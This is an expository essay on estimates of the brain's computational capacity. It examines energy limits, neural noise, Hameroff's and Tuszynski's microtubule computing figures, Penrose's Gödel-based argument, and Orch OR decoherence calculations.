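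In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss used energy to argue that human-level machines are far off. He wrote that a computer with the capabilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, a trillion times what the brain uses, and that closing the gap would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that, at the average energy use per operation of computers at the time, 10 terawatts would support 4 × 10^20 operations per second, which is more than most brain estimates. For 10^15 operations per second, computers with that average energy use would need 25 megawatts, and V100 processors would need about 3 kilowatts.

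Sandberg also doubted that a machine would have to repeat the brain's operations. A person takes about an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer takes microseconds because it represents the items far more compactly.

### What a neuron sends to other cells

A process inside a neuron can affect behaviour only if it changes the signals the neuron sends to other cells. Spikes are the main signal, but neurons also release chemicals that spread through the tissue, and some pass current directly to their neighbours. The change may come later, as when a chemical reaction strengthens a synapse and so alters the signals it transmits the next day.

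Christiano estimates that a spike carries about 10 bits. This is the figure if a neuron fires about once per second and its timing matters to the nearest millisecond, since each spike can then occur at any of about 1,000 moments. He puts the brain's total communication at about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 GPU exchanges about 10^12 bytes per second with its own memory and 3 × 10^11 with other chips.

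If the brain had the same ratio of computation to communication as the V100, it would perform at most about 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts made a similar comparison with eight supercomputers and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives neither result much weight, because the ratio varies between tasks and has changed as computers developed, and because evolution faced different constraints than chip designers do.

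These comparisons also can't rule out a very large computation behind a small signal. At 10^28 operations per second, each of 10^11 neurons would perform 10^17 operations every second and send out about 10 bits, or 10^16 operations per bit. Some problems need even more operations per bit. RSA-240 is a 240-digit number, about 800 bits long, made by multiplying two primes. Finding the primes took the equivalent of one processor core working for about 900 years. At a few billion steps per second, that is about 10^20 steps, or 10^17 for each bit of the number.

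Factoring is a counterexample to the energy limit as well. The philosopher of physics David Wallace pointed out to Carlsmith that a product of two primes has only one prime factorisation. The factors also determine the product, so a computer could in principle find them without erasing any information.

So we can't reject a high estimate just because neurons send few bits. But a simpler rule may predict the same signals, and researchers can look for one by fitting a model to recordings of a neuron's inputs and outputs. If a small model predicts the outputs well across the conditions the neuron normally meets, a machine doesn't need to simulate the processes inside the neuron.

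Factoring is also unusual because the answer depends on every digit of the input. If you change one digit of RSA-240, the factors you found are useless. A neuron's inputs are never that exact, since synapses often fail to release any transmitter when a spike arrives. If a neuron were as sensitive to its inputs as factoring is, its output would be close to random noise.

### Noise from moving molecules

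At body temperature, molecules collide constantly and exchange energies of around kT. Sandberg has argued elsewhere that if behaviour depended on microscopic details, it would be erratic, because heat keeps changing those details. People can reliably recognise faces and carry out plans, so whatever controls these abilities must withstand these changes.

A molecular state can withstand heat if leaving it takes enough energy. The chance that a random collision supplies an energy E falls roughly as e^(−E/kT). This factor is one half for E = kT ln 2, and about 1 in 70 billion for 25 kT, the energy from one ATP molecule. But a cell that strengthens its signals to overcome noise also releases more heat, and Kaplan argues that such a process can't be reversible, so protection from noise makes the energy limit harder to escape.

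Small disturbances may still change which neurons fire and when. Sandberg describes a study by Monteforte and Wolf of a simple model network, in which tiny differences between two starting states grew until the spike patterns diverged. The network lost about one bit of information about its earlier state per neuron per spike. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* suggests that neurons could even amplify nanometre-scale quantum events enough to affect brain function.

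Behaviour can remain stable despite this kind of amplification. In a chaotic system, two histories can diverge in detail while following the same general pattern, so a person might make the same decision with a different sequence of spikes. If so, a simulation would need to reproduce the overall pattern of spikes but could ignore the molecular events that set their exact timing.

Noise can be useful as well as harmful. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* describes a simulated network that learns to recognise objects in images, with synapses that release transmitter at random. The randomness saves energy and helps the network learn new things without losing what it has already learned. These benefits don't support a high estimate of the brain's processing power, because a computer can imitate random release by drawing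 one random number for each arriving spike. Simulating the molecules would be necessary only if their states carried information that a random number couldn't replace.

The brain can also average noise out. If 100 neurons represent the same quantity and their errors are independent, their average has a tenth of the error of one neuron. This may be how some animals detect very fine differences with imprecise neurons. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to timing differences of less than 10 microseconds, about a hundredth of the length of a spike. Fine timing may therefore matter even though individual cells are noisy, and some models may need time steps shorter than a millisecond.

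Averaging across neurons that represent the same quantity usually points to lower estimates, because a digital computer can store the quantity once. The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that single neurons are probably too unreliable to represent a quantity on their own, which would explain why so many neurons represent the same one. Wärnberg and Kumar suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If only those dimensions matter to behaviour, a machine could work without simulating individual neurons or anything inside them, and it might need less than 10^13 FLOP/s.

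## Microtubules as computers inside the neuron

The highest estimates of the brain's processing power assume that microtubules compute. The best-known advocate of this idea is Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona. In 1972, as a medical student working in a cancer laboratory, he became fascinated by the way microtubules pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides, and wondered what guided them. In *Ultimate Computing: Biomolecular Consciousness and NanoTechnology*, Hameroff (1987) proposed that the cytoskeleton, the network of protein filaments inside a cell, acts as the cell's nervous system. Microtubules are the stiffest part of this network.

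Microtubules have other, undisputed jobs. They hold a cell in shape and serve as tracks for motor proteins carrying materials. In a neuron's axon, these materials move at up to 5,000 nanometres per second. Hameroff thought these jobs needed a controller and saw no candidate other than microtubules that could organise a cell from moment to moment.

He also pointed to single-celled animals such as the paramecium, which behaves in complex ways without neurons or synapses. Its behavior shows that a cell can process information without synapses, but it doesn't show that microtubules do the processing, because a paramecium also has an electrically active membrane and thousands of kinds of interacting molecules.

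### The lattice and its update rule

The wall of a microtubule is made of a protein called tubulin. Two similar halves, alpha and beta, join to form a dimer 8 nanometres long. Dimers line up end to end in strands, and usually 13 strands lie side by side to form a hollow tube 25 nanometres across. Each dimer has six neighbours, two in its own strand and two in each adjacent strand.

This regular pattern resembles a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell repeatedly updates its state based on the states of its neighbours. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is either alive or dead and follows four simple rules. Given the right starting pattern, the Game of Life can carry out any computation.

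Craddock (2008), in *An Assessment of the Information Processing Capabilities of Neuronal Microtubules*, describes the first model that treated a microtubule this way, which Smith, Watt and Hameroff published in 1984. Each dimer has one mobile electron, which sits in either the alpha half or the beta half, and its position is the dimer's state. The charges in the six neighbours exert a force on the electron, and the model uses only the part of the force that acts along the tube:

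net force = sum over six neighbours of (K × y ÷ r^3)

Here r is the distance to the neighbour, y is the part of that distance measured along the tube, and K sets the strength of the force. If the net force points towards the alpha half, the dimer takes the alpha state; otherwise it takes the beta state. The program calculates the force on every dimer before it changes any, so all the dimers switch at once.

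Smith and colleagues started with every dimer in the beta state except for a few in alpha. Some of the resulting patterns stayed still, some oscillated, and some travelled along the tube. The travelling ones are called gliders, after similar patterns in the Game of Life. The modellers suggested that stable patterns could store memories and that gliders could process information when they meet. In 1989 Hameroff, Rasmussen and Mansson added a threshold that the force had to exceed before a dimer switched state. The threshold represented temperature, acidity and other conditions in the cell, and many of the patterns depended on its value.

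Later models connected several microtubules. In *Emergent computation in microtubule model networks*, Rasmussen, Karampurwala and colleagues linked them with simulated versions of the proteins that join real microtubules. *Adaptive behavior in sub neural microtubule automata* (1990) reports that such networks can learn, form associations and send signals backwards.

These simulations show that a lattice following this kind of rule could compute, but they are not evidence that tubulin follows the rule, because the programmers built it in. Craddock, who did his thesis under the microtubule physicist Jack Tuszynski, thinks the 1984 model made microtubule computing feasible, but he calls its rules and patterns "somewhat arbitrary".

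The models also need a clock, since all the dimers switch at the same moment. *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* (2014) recounts how Hameroff and his colleagues took one from the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, who had argued that electric dipoles (separated positive and negative charges) in a regular structure could oscillate in step if something supplied them with energy. Without a clock, a realistic model should update its dimers one at a time, and Craddock warns that this can change an automaton's behaviour profoundly. Stephen Wolfram sorted automata into four classes, including class III, which is chaotic, and class IV, which has long-lived local structures and is the only one that seems suited to computing. Craddock built a microtubule model, and his illustrations include a class IV pattern for dimers that update together and a class III pattern for dimers that update separately.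 If real dimers don't switch together, there may be no gliders to compute with.

### From tubulins to operations per second

Hameroff gets his estimate by counting each switch of a tubulin dimer as one operation. In Skeptiko's *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, a podcast interview, he calculates:

10^8 tubulins × 10^7 switches per second = 10^15 operations per second in each neuron

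With 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^26 operations per second for the brain. He compares this with about 10^15 for the whole brain on the usual AI researchers' count, so a single neuron would do as much as they credit to all of them. (He describes their count as 1,000 synapses per neuron, each switching 1,000 times per second, which actually gives 10^17.)

Other versions use different inputs. In 2014 Hameroff assumed 10^9 tubulins per neuron at the same speed and got 10^27. His essay *Consciousness Connects Our Brains to the Fundamental Level of the Universe*, on the site Writings by Ray Kurzweil, reaches the same total with a hundredth as many tubulins switching a hundred times as fast, and so does Craddock.

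| Version | Tubulins per neuron | Switches per second | Operations per second in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value of each input | 10^7 | 10^7 | 10^25 |
| Skeptiko interview | 10^8 | 10^7 | 10^26 |
| Hameroff, 2014 | 10^9 | 10^7 | 10^27 |
| Craddock and Hameroff's essay | 10^7 | 10^9 | 10^27 |
| Highest value of each input | 10^9 | 10^9 | 10^29 |

The estimates differ because nobody has settled how many tubulins a neuron contains or how fast they switch. Neurons vary greatly in size, which could account for some of the difference in the number of tubulins. The switching speed is more of a guess. In 2014 Hameroff introduced the figure of ten million switches per second with the words "for example", and the nanosecond estimates take their speed from how fast proteins can change shape.

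The essay also says that all biological cells typically contain about 10^7 tubulins, and suggests that this could explain how single-celled organisms adapt without a nervous system. But by the same arithmetic, a liver cell would have as much processing power as a neuron. The tubulin count therefore can't explain why brains think and livers don't. Explaining that would require knowing what the microtubules in neurons do differently.

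If every change of state counted as an operation, a glass of water would perform more than 10^36 operations per second. It contains nearly 10^25 molecules, each of which turns to face a new direction within a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). These turns are random and nothing uses the result, so we don't call them computing. Hameroff's number measures processing power only if tubulin differs from water in both respects.

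### How Tuszynski reached 10^28

Tuszynski (2006), a physicist at the University of Alberta, gave each dimer more than two states. A dimer has two short protein tails, and his group's simulations suggested that each tail can stand up or lie down, which gives four combinations. He allowed four states for the electrons inside the dimer. Finally, he counted two energy states, depending on whether the dimer has split its molecule of GTP, a fuel similar to ATP. Together these make:

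4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states per dimer

A medium-sized microtubule has 1,250 rings of 13 dimers, or 16,250 dimers. From this Tuszynski gets about 100 kilobytes per microtubule and a gigabyte per neuron, which implies 10,000 microtubules in each neuron. He then assumes ten billion neurons and about one change of state per nanosecond:

10^10 neurons × 10^9 bytes × 10^9 changes per second = 10^28

Tuszynski states a result of 10^28, though Carlsmith gives it as 10^21. The higher figure is correct because it follows from Tuszynski's inputs of 10^19 bytes and changes on a scale of nanoseconds. A result of 10^21 would require each byte to change only 100 times per second. His estimate is therefore at the top of the range of sub-neuronal estimates.

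Tuszynski's calculation overstates a microtubule's storage by a factor of about ten. A dimer with 32 states can store five bits, because 2^5 is 32, so a microtubule with 16,250 dimers could store about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. He may have multiplied by 32 instead of five, or confused kilobits with kilobytes. But he also assumed ten billion neurons, when the brain has about 86 billion. The two errors nearly cancel, and correcting both gives 9 × 10^27.

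Tuszynski's last step is harder to fix. He multiplies bytes, which measure storage, by a switching speed and calls the result "flops". The result is actually how much stored information could change each second, since a tail that flips up has not added or multiplied anything. One of his three kinds of state also can't change every nanosecond, because a dimer splits its GTP after it joins a microtubule and generally keeps the resulting GDP until it leaves. Removing that state makes little difference to the total, since each dimer would still store four bits.

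Tuszynski called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and described it as conservative. His total matches the figure *Wired* printed in 2008. Anyone who repeats that figure needs to make assumptions about as strong as his, including that every dimer holds several useful bits and that those bits change meaningfully every nanosecond.

### Whether microtubules process information

Hameroff describes experiments in which Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Tsukuba, Japan, measured fast electrical effects in microtubules. The group assembled microtubules from animal brain tubulin on an insulated surface and attached four electrodes to a single tube, two to apply alternating current and two to record the response. At certain frequencies, ranging from thousands to billions of cycles per second, the tube's resistance dropped steeply, even at room temperature. Hameroff's figure of ten million lies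 within that range.

If this is correct, something in a microtubule can respond at the speed he needs. But many objects, such as wine glasses, resonate without computing. The experimenters drove the tube from outside, whereas the automaton needs each dimer to respond to its neighbours and to hold a state that can differ from those of other dimers. If all the dimers oscillated in step, you could infer the state of every dimer from any one of them, so the whole tube would carry hardly more information than a single dimer. Such an oscillation might serve as the automaton's clock, but the data would have to come from something else.

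Other experiments suggest that microtubules can amplify electrical signals and carry waves along their length. In *Towards Cytoskeleton Computers*, Adamatzky, Tuszynski and colleagues (2018) wanted to use these effects to build computers from microtubules and actin, a thinner filament in the cytoskeleton. In their simulations, signals that collided where actin filaments meet could act as AND, OR and NOT gates, the basic parts of a digital circuit. But they wrote that there were "almost no experimental results on actual processing of information" in the cytoskeleton. They also said researchers would have to find out whether such signals stand out enough from noise before they could record them with an array of electrodes. These reservations are significant because the team was trying to make the idea work and one of its members had produced the 10^28 estimate.

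It is also unclear how a neuron would feed information into its microtubules. *Electric and magnetic fields inside neurons*, which assumes that microtubules may process information, suggests the local electric field as the input and estimates its strength at about 10 volts per metre. Moving one electron through this field across the roughly 4 nanometres between the two halves of a dimer changes its energy by 6 × 10^-27 joules, which is less than two millionths of the thermal energy kT. Heat would swamp such a small effect on any single dimer. The field could still have an effect if it acted on many dimers at once or if something amplified it, but the input would then contain much less detail than a separate state for every dimer. The paper states that the details of how tubulin interacts with the field are unknown, and it calls several earlier models flawed, including Tuszynski's and Hameroff's.

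Dimers exert much stronger forces on each other than this field exerts on them, because they are only nanometres apart. How much stronger depends on the dielectric constant of the material between them, which measures how strongly the material weakens electric forces. Craddock considered values from 2 to 10 for tubulin, compared with about 80 for water. The surrounding water also damps the dimers' oscillations, and *On Quantum Mechanical Aspects of Microtubules* represents this effect as a viscous force.

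A more modest proposal is that microtubules store memories. When a synapse is active, calcium enters the cell and switches on an enzyme called CaMKII, which helps to strengthen the synapse. Craddock, Tuszynski and Hameroff used computer models to argue that CaMKII could also attach phosphate groups to tubulin in patterns that encode a memory. This would fit the speed at which memories form and give the brain much more storage. But it would do little to support Hameroff's estimate, because a pattern that has to last for years can't also change ten million times per second. The pattern would also have to survive changes in the microtubules themselves, which constantly grow and shrink in most cells, though Hameroff says the ones in neurons are unusually stable.

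Much of the remaining evidence is indirect. Craddock mentions that neurons in the visual cortex make large amounts of tubulin during a critical period of development, that researchers have linked Alzheimer's disease to the breakdown of microtubules, and that anaesthetics affect the cytoskeleton as well as receptors on the cell surface. We would expect all of this even if microtubules only supported the cell and carried its supplies, since growing neurons need new scaffolding and a neuron without working transport would soon fail.

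Critics have had the same difficulty. In 1995 the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out that gout patients take colchicine, a drug that breaks up microtubules, and remain conscious. Hameroff replied that colchicine doesn't pass from the blood into the brain, that it attacks only microtubules that are growing and shrinking, and that injecting it directly into the brains of mice impaired them profoundly. His first point seems enough to defeat the objection, but the mouse result does little to support his theory, because destroying the transport system in the animals' neurons would impair them whether or not microtubules compute.

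Hameroff also tested ultrasound at eight million cycles per second, which he reasoned should make microtubules vibrate. He tried it on his own head first and felt a rush of energy about a minute later. He and his colleagues then gave pain patients 15 seconds of ultrasound or a placebo, and reported that the patients' mood was better for 40 minutes after the ultrasound. But ultrasound also shakes membranes and everything else in its path, so even a reliable effect on mood would not show that microtubules caused it.

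A convincing experiment would change the pattern of tubulin states in a living neuron without disrupting transport in the cell, and show that the neuron's spikes or synapses changed depending on the pattern. To support the estimate of 10^26 operations per second, it would also have to show that patterns lasting less than a microsecond affect spikes or synapses. A spike lasts about a millisecond, long enough for each tubulin to switch 10,000 times at Hameroff's speed.

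### The energy test

If each of Hameroff's operations erases a bit, the Landauer limit means that his total would release at least:

10^26 × (3 × 10^-21) = 3 × 10^5 watts

This is 300 kilowatts, about 15,000 times the power the brain uses, and enough to heat a brain to boiling point in about a second. Hameroff's lowest total, 10^25, would still need 30 kilowatts.

Real switches would probably release more heat than the Landauer limit. According to *Towards Experimental Tests of Quantum Effects in Cytoskeletal Proteins*, a free tubulin needs about 30 times the energy of thermal noise to change shape, which is more than 40 times that limit. If each switch released that much heat, 10^26 switches per second would need 13 megawatts. With 10^8 tubulins in each of 10^11 neurons, the brain's 20 watts would let each tubulin switch about 16 times per second.

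In 2012 McKemmish and colleagues made a version of this objection, arguing that switching tubulin would take an enormous amount of energy and generate heat. They had in mind early diagrams in which the whole protein flexed. Hameroff agreed that flexing would take too much energy, but said that the diagrams were misleading and that only the dipoles inside the protein switch, while its atoms barely move. This could avoid the 13 megawatts but not the 300 kilowatts, because the Landauer limit applies to any mechanism that erases a bit, however little it moves.

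He could instead say that the switching is reversible and erases nothing. Reversible cellular automata exist, and Adamatzky and colleagues hoped to build reversible gates from waves of ions on filaments. But the published microtubule models don't seem to be reversible. Craddock describes a family of them, based on the Ising model from physics, in which each update lowers the energy of the lattice and the excess escapes, for example as heat. A lattice that settles into the same stable pattern from several starting arrangements has also erased the differences between them. A reversible model would need a different rule and an explanation of how dimers surrounded by warm water follow it with almost no friction.

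One could also reply that 10^26 is a capacity, and that most tubulins are idle most of the time. The brain would have enough energy for this if no more than about one in 15,000 of the possible switches took place. But it would then perform less than 7 × 10^21 operations per second, which is the limit we started with. The theory could still be true, but 10^26 would no longer be an estimate of how much the brain actually computes.

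Alternatively, heat could make the tubulins switch at random. A tail that takes energy from the surrounding water and returns it uses no fuel, so 10^26 random switches per second are physically possible. But the molecules in a glass of water also switch at random, and a computer can replace this switching with random numbers if it matters at all.

According to its abstract, Tuszynski's talk *What if the human brain IS a supercomputer?* compares the brain's power consumption and the clock speeds of biological processes with the energy needed to erase information.

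### Hameroff and Kurzweil at the Singularity Summit

In October 2009 Hameroff spoke at the Singularity Summit, mostly about consciousness and brain waves. He also said that his microtubule model gives the brain 10^25 operations per second. Live coverage in The New Atlantis (2009) doesn't list his inputs, but the lowest figures he and his colleagues have used, 10^7 tubulins per neuron switching 10^7 times per second, give that total for 10^11 neurons.

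The magazine's reporter thought all such counts ridiculous, because neither brains nor computers have a basic unit of operation, and one computer may need thousands of operations for a step that another does in one. That objection is too strong for computers, because we can compare their speeds on a standard task such as adding two numbers. But it is a good objection to Hameroff's count, since nobody knows what task a tubulin performs when it switches.

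Hameroff told Skeptiko that his estimate was "pushing the goalpost way, way downstream into the future". Going from 10^16 to 10^25 calculations per second for the same money takes 30 doublings, or 45 years at 18 months each. Reaching 10^26 takes 33 doublings, or 50 years. In 2023, $1,000 bought roughly 10^14 calculations per second. If that amount doubles every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy 10^25 in the early 2070s and 10^26 in the mid-2070s.

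Kurzweil also spoke at the 2009 meeting, in response to other speakers. According to The New Atlantis, he said he didn't think that quantum phenomena were involved in brain processes or that a machine would need quantum computing to pass the Turing test. He had left microtubules out of his estimate in *The Singularity Is Near* for the same reason. But that reason doesn't rebut Hameroff's estimate, which doesn't depend on quantum effects. The 1980s automaton is classical, and Hameroff told Skeptiko that he had reached 10^26 "without even bringing in the quantum business".

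Kurzweil could have given a better reply by accepting Hameroff's number and a predicted date 26 years later, since his 2001 curve takes only that long to go from 10^16 to 10^26. That reply is weaker now that hardware has fallen behind the curve. He could also have used his argument that engineers can reproduce what a brain region does without simulating its cells. That argument has held up better, and it applies to microtubules as much as to any other part of a neuron.

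A discovery that microtubules compute might speed up the development of computers. If they performed 10^26 useful operations per second on 20 watts, they would do more than ten trillion times as much per joule as a V100 processor. Tubulin assembles itself into tubes in a laboratory dish, and both Tuszynski and Adamatzky's group have proposed building devices from it. The estimated delay of 45 or 50 years assumes that engineers would rely only on improvements in ordinary chips.

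Hameroff once had a similar idea. According to Singularity Weblog, his book *Ultimate Computing* ended with a vision of large arrays of microtubules into which people could download their consciousness. A few years later he decided that classical information processing could not explain consciousness, even if it happened inside microtubules. He then began working with the physicist Roger Penrose on the quantum theory that Hameroff and Penrose (2014) review in *Consciousness in the universe*.

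## Penrose's claim that the brain does what no computer can

Penrose argues that human understanding is not computable, so no program can reproduce it, however fast the computer. If he is right, the hardware forecast fails altogether, whereas Hameroff's counts of 10^25 to 10^27 operations per second would only delay the forecast date by decades. The formula for the delay, T × log2(k), would not apply, because no multiple k of the original brain estimate would be high enough.

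A computable problem can still be very hard. Factoring RSA-240 took centuries of processor time, but a program that tries every possible factor is certain to finish eventually. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that there are problems no program can solve. One is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. You can run the program and wait, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never. Turing showed that no single program gives the right answer in every case, however fast the computer running it.

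### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Penrose bases his claim that people can do something non-computable on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. Gödel showed that if a formal system F is consistent and can handle basic arithmetic, there is a true statement that F can't prove. Penrose's version of this statement, G(F), is that F is consistent.

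Penrose (1996) recalls that he learned the theorem as a graduate student at Cambridge, in a logic course he attended for general interest. Until then he had thought of the mind more or less as a computer. The argument he drew from the theorem, and published in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method mathematicians can use to establish truths.
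2. Mathematicians trust their methods, so they can see that F is sound and therefore consistent.
3. They can therefore see that G(F) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F can't prove G(F).
5. Mathematicians can therefore establish a truth that F can't, which contradicts the first step.

Any program that proves theorems corresponds to a formal system, so if the argument works, no program captures everything mathematicians can do.

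The problem is in the second step. Mathematicians may trust their methods, but to conclude that F is consistent they would have to recognise F as a description of those methods. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F might be as complicated as a simulation of a whole brain. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as hard to understand as the program, and nobody could tell by inspecting them that they lead only to truths. Brain scans might reveal which system we are, but that information would come from outside F, and there is no contradiction in using it to learn that G(F) is true. So we could be a sound formal system without being able to recognise that system as sound.

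In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose accepts that this is logically possible but finds it very implausible. He argues that our ancestors gained nothing from abstract mathematics, so natural selection had no reason to produce an algorithm that answers questions correctly even beyond the standard axioms of set theory. He thinks it favoured a general ability to understand, and that this ability isn't computational. The first claim seems plausible, but the second doesn't follow from it, because evolution could just as well have favoured a general ability to learn and reason that a computer could also have.

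Penrose makes a similar point about AI. Even if a robot mathematician is too complicated to understand, its builders know the procedures that produced it, and he argues that they could use those procedures to construct its formal system. But they could know how the robot learned without knowing that everything it learned is true.

*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. A mathematician who supposes "I am F" (short for "F captures all my methods of proof") can infer that F is sound, because she trusts her own reasoning. Adding the supposition to F gives a larger system, F'. If she is F, then F' is also sound, so G(F') is true. F' should be able to prove everything she can work out on the supposition that she is F, but it can't prove G(F'). This contradiction means that she isn't F, whichever system F is.

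Chalmers thought this argument was much better than the first and that most critics had missed it. But he objected that the contradiction comes from assuming that she knows her own reasoning is consistent, not from assuming that she is a computer.

To show this, he constructs a sentence G that amounts to "I do not believe G". Suppose a reasoner is certain that she is consistent. If she believed G, she would notice that she believed it, and since G denies this, she would have contradicted herself. She can work this out, so she knows that if she is consistent, she doesn't believe G. But that is what G states, so she also knows that if she is consistent, G is true. Since she is certain of her consistency, she comes to believe G and so contradicts herself. The argument doesn't assume that she follows a program, so a mind that used non-computable physics would end up in the same contradiction.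 Chalmers concludes that we may be consistent but can't know it for certain.

Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only if the reasoner has to judge every kind of sentence. He limits his argument to statements that some particular computation never stops. Goldbach's conjecture is one, since it amounts to the claim that a program searching for an even number above two that isn't the sum of two primes will never stop. A being that judged only such statements and was always right could also know that it was always right. It would never have to judge Chalmers's sentence, because that sentence is about the being's own verdicts, which no computation produces.

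With this reply, Penrose has found a real difference between a non-computable being and a computer. The being could be certain of its own reliability about these statements, while a computer that was equally certain would contradict itself, because a sentence about the computer's verdicts would be a statement about a computation. But this helps his argument only if human mathematicians have that certainty. They may just be confident, after long experience, that their methods work, and a computer could be confident in the same way. Gottlob Frege trusted his attempt to put set theory on a formal basis, but it turned out to be inconsistent.

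Penrose regards such cases as correctable errors, and warns that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse too. But Chalmers claims only that we can't be certain it is sound, and science is possible without that certainty. Most logicians and philosophers who have written about Penrose's argument reject it, though they disagree about which step fails.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a person produces only a finite number of words and actions in a lifetime, so some program could produce exactly the same ones. Penrose answered that a table of replies to every possible question would need exponentially more storage than the person has, and that whoever filled it in would need to understand the questions. He is right that such a table is hopeless in practice, but Maudlin's point still limits what the argument could show about machines. Gödel's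 theorem rules out a program that answers every possible question of a certain kind, but a program wouldn't need to do that to answer every question anybody will actually ask.

### Why Penrose needs new physics

If the brain does something non-computable, some physical process inside it must be non-computable too. Known physics doesn't seem to include such a process. Given enough time, a computer can approximate the behavior of planets, electric fields and molecules as closely as anyone likes.

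Ordinary quantum mechanics wouldn't let the brain do what no computer can. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in a superposition, a combination of the states 0 and 1. A classical computer can do any calculation a quantum computer can by tracking every combination of the qubits' states, but the number of combinations doubles with each added qubit, and 50 qubits require about 10^15 numbers. A quantum computer may therefore be enormously faster at some problems, such as factoring, but it can't solve the halting problem.

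If the brain were an ordinary quantum computer, classical computers might need even more than Tuszynski's 10^28 operations per second to keep up with it, but engineers could try to match it with quantum computers. If Penrose is right, quantum computers could not match it either, and engineers would have to build a device that uses the same unknown physics as the brain.

Penrose looked for this physics in the measurement problem. Left alone, a superposition changes smoothly and predictably according to the Schrödinger equation. When somebody measures it, it jumps at random to one of its possible states. Physicists disagree about what causes the jump, since measuring devices are made of atoms that should obey the Schrödinger equation too.

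Penrose thinks that gravity causes it. According to general relativity, a mass curves the space and time around it, so an object in a superposition of two places would produce a superposition of two differently curved spacetimes. He proposes that this is unstable and collapses to one of the two. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier suggested a similar scheme. Hameroff and Penrose give the average time before the collapse as:

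τ ≈ ħ ÷ E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10^-34 joule-seconds. E_G is the energy it would take to move one copy of the object out of the other against their gravitational attraction. This energy is larger for heavier objects and wider separations, so those superpositions collapse sooner. An isolated electron might stay in a superposition for thousands of years, whereas a 10-kilogram cat's superposition would collapse in far less than 10^-43 seconds.

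In Orch OR, short for "orchestrated objective reduction", the superposition involves many tubulins. Synaptic signals and the proteins attached to microtubules organise it, and it develops as a quantum computation until gravity collapses it. The collapse leaves the tubulins in definite states, which influence whether the neuron fires. In the theory, each collapse is a moment of consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose give 40 moments per second as an example, which matches the brain rhythm they consider the best measurable sign of consciousness. Each superposition would then last about 25 milliseconds, and E_G would be about 4 × 10^-33 joules, a trillionth of the thermal energy kT.

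The formula gives only the average time to collapse. It doesn't determine which state the tubulins end up in, and Penrose needs a non-computable influence on that outcome. He conceded in 1996 that the theory he expects to supply one "has yet to be discovered". An experiment that confirmed the formula would therefore provide no evidence that the outcome is non-computable.

Hameroff and Penrose also cite recordings from the cortex of awake animals, in which the voltage at which a neuron fires varied from one spike to the next. They suggest that processes in microtubules could explain this variation, but ordinary causes, such as ion channels opening at random, could also produce it.

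### How long a superposition could last in the brain

An object's surroundings can easily disrupt a superposition. If an object is in two places at once and a water molecule bounces off it, the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the object was. After many such collisions, or even one, the object behaves as if it had been in a single place all along. Physicists call this decoherence, and many quantum computers run close to absolute zero to limit it. Orch OR also needs protection from decoherence. Hameroff and Penrose accept that if the surroundings become part of the superposition, the collapse may come much sooner and its outcome will be random, which would hide any non-computable influence.

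Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition of firing and not firing. In this state, about a million sodium ions would be both inside and outside its membrane. Collisions with other ions and with water molecules would destroy the superposition in about 10^-20 seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink, a moving boundary between two stretches of tubulin whose dipoles point in opposite directions. He supposed that a kink was in two places at once. A nearby ion doesn't have to hit it to cause decoherence, because the electric force between them is enough:

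τ ≈ a^3 × √(mkT) ÷ (g × N × q^2 × s)

In this formula, a is the distance to the ion, m is the ion's mass and g is the constant for electric forces. The kink carries N charges of size q, and s is the distance between its two positions. Using about a thousand charges and positions at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of a microtubule, Tegmark calculated a time of about 10^-13 seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is more than ten orders of magnitude longer, so he concluded that the brain is a classical system.

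In 2002 Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński replied in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* that Orch OR puts each tubulin in a superposition of two shapes and doesn't involve kinks. The atomic nuclei are displaced by only about their own width, which makes s about ten million times smaller than Tegmark assumed. The three also treated tubulin as a dipole instead of a net charge, and assumed that the surrounding material weakens electric forces tenfold. These changes raised the estimated lifetime to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds. If a gel of actin filaments surrounds the microtubules and keeps ions away, the estimate becomes 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds, which would be long enough.

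Two years later, *Quantum Models of Mind* added two more estimates, both much shorter than those of Hagan and colleagues.

| Source | What is in superposition | Lifetime in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Tegmark | A kink in a microtubule | 10^-13 |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Hagan and colleagues | The same, shielded by gel | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
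| *Quantum Models of Mind* | A microtubule, disturbed by ions | 10^-9 |
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | A microtubule, disturbed through dipoles | 10^-16 |

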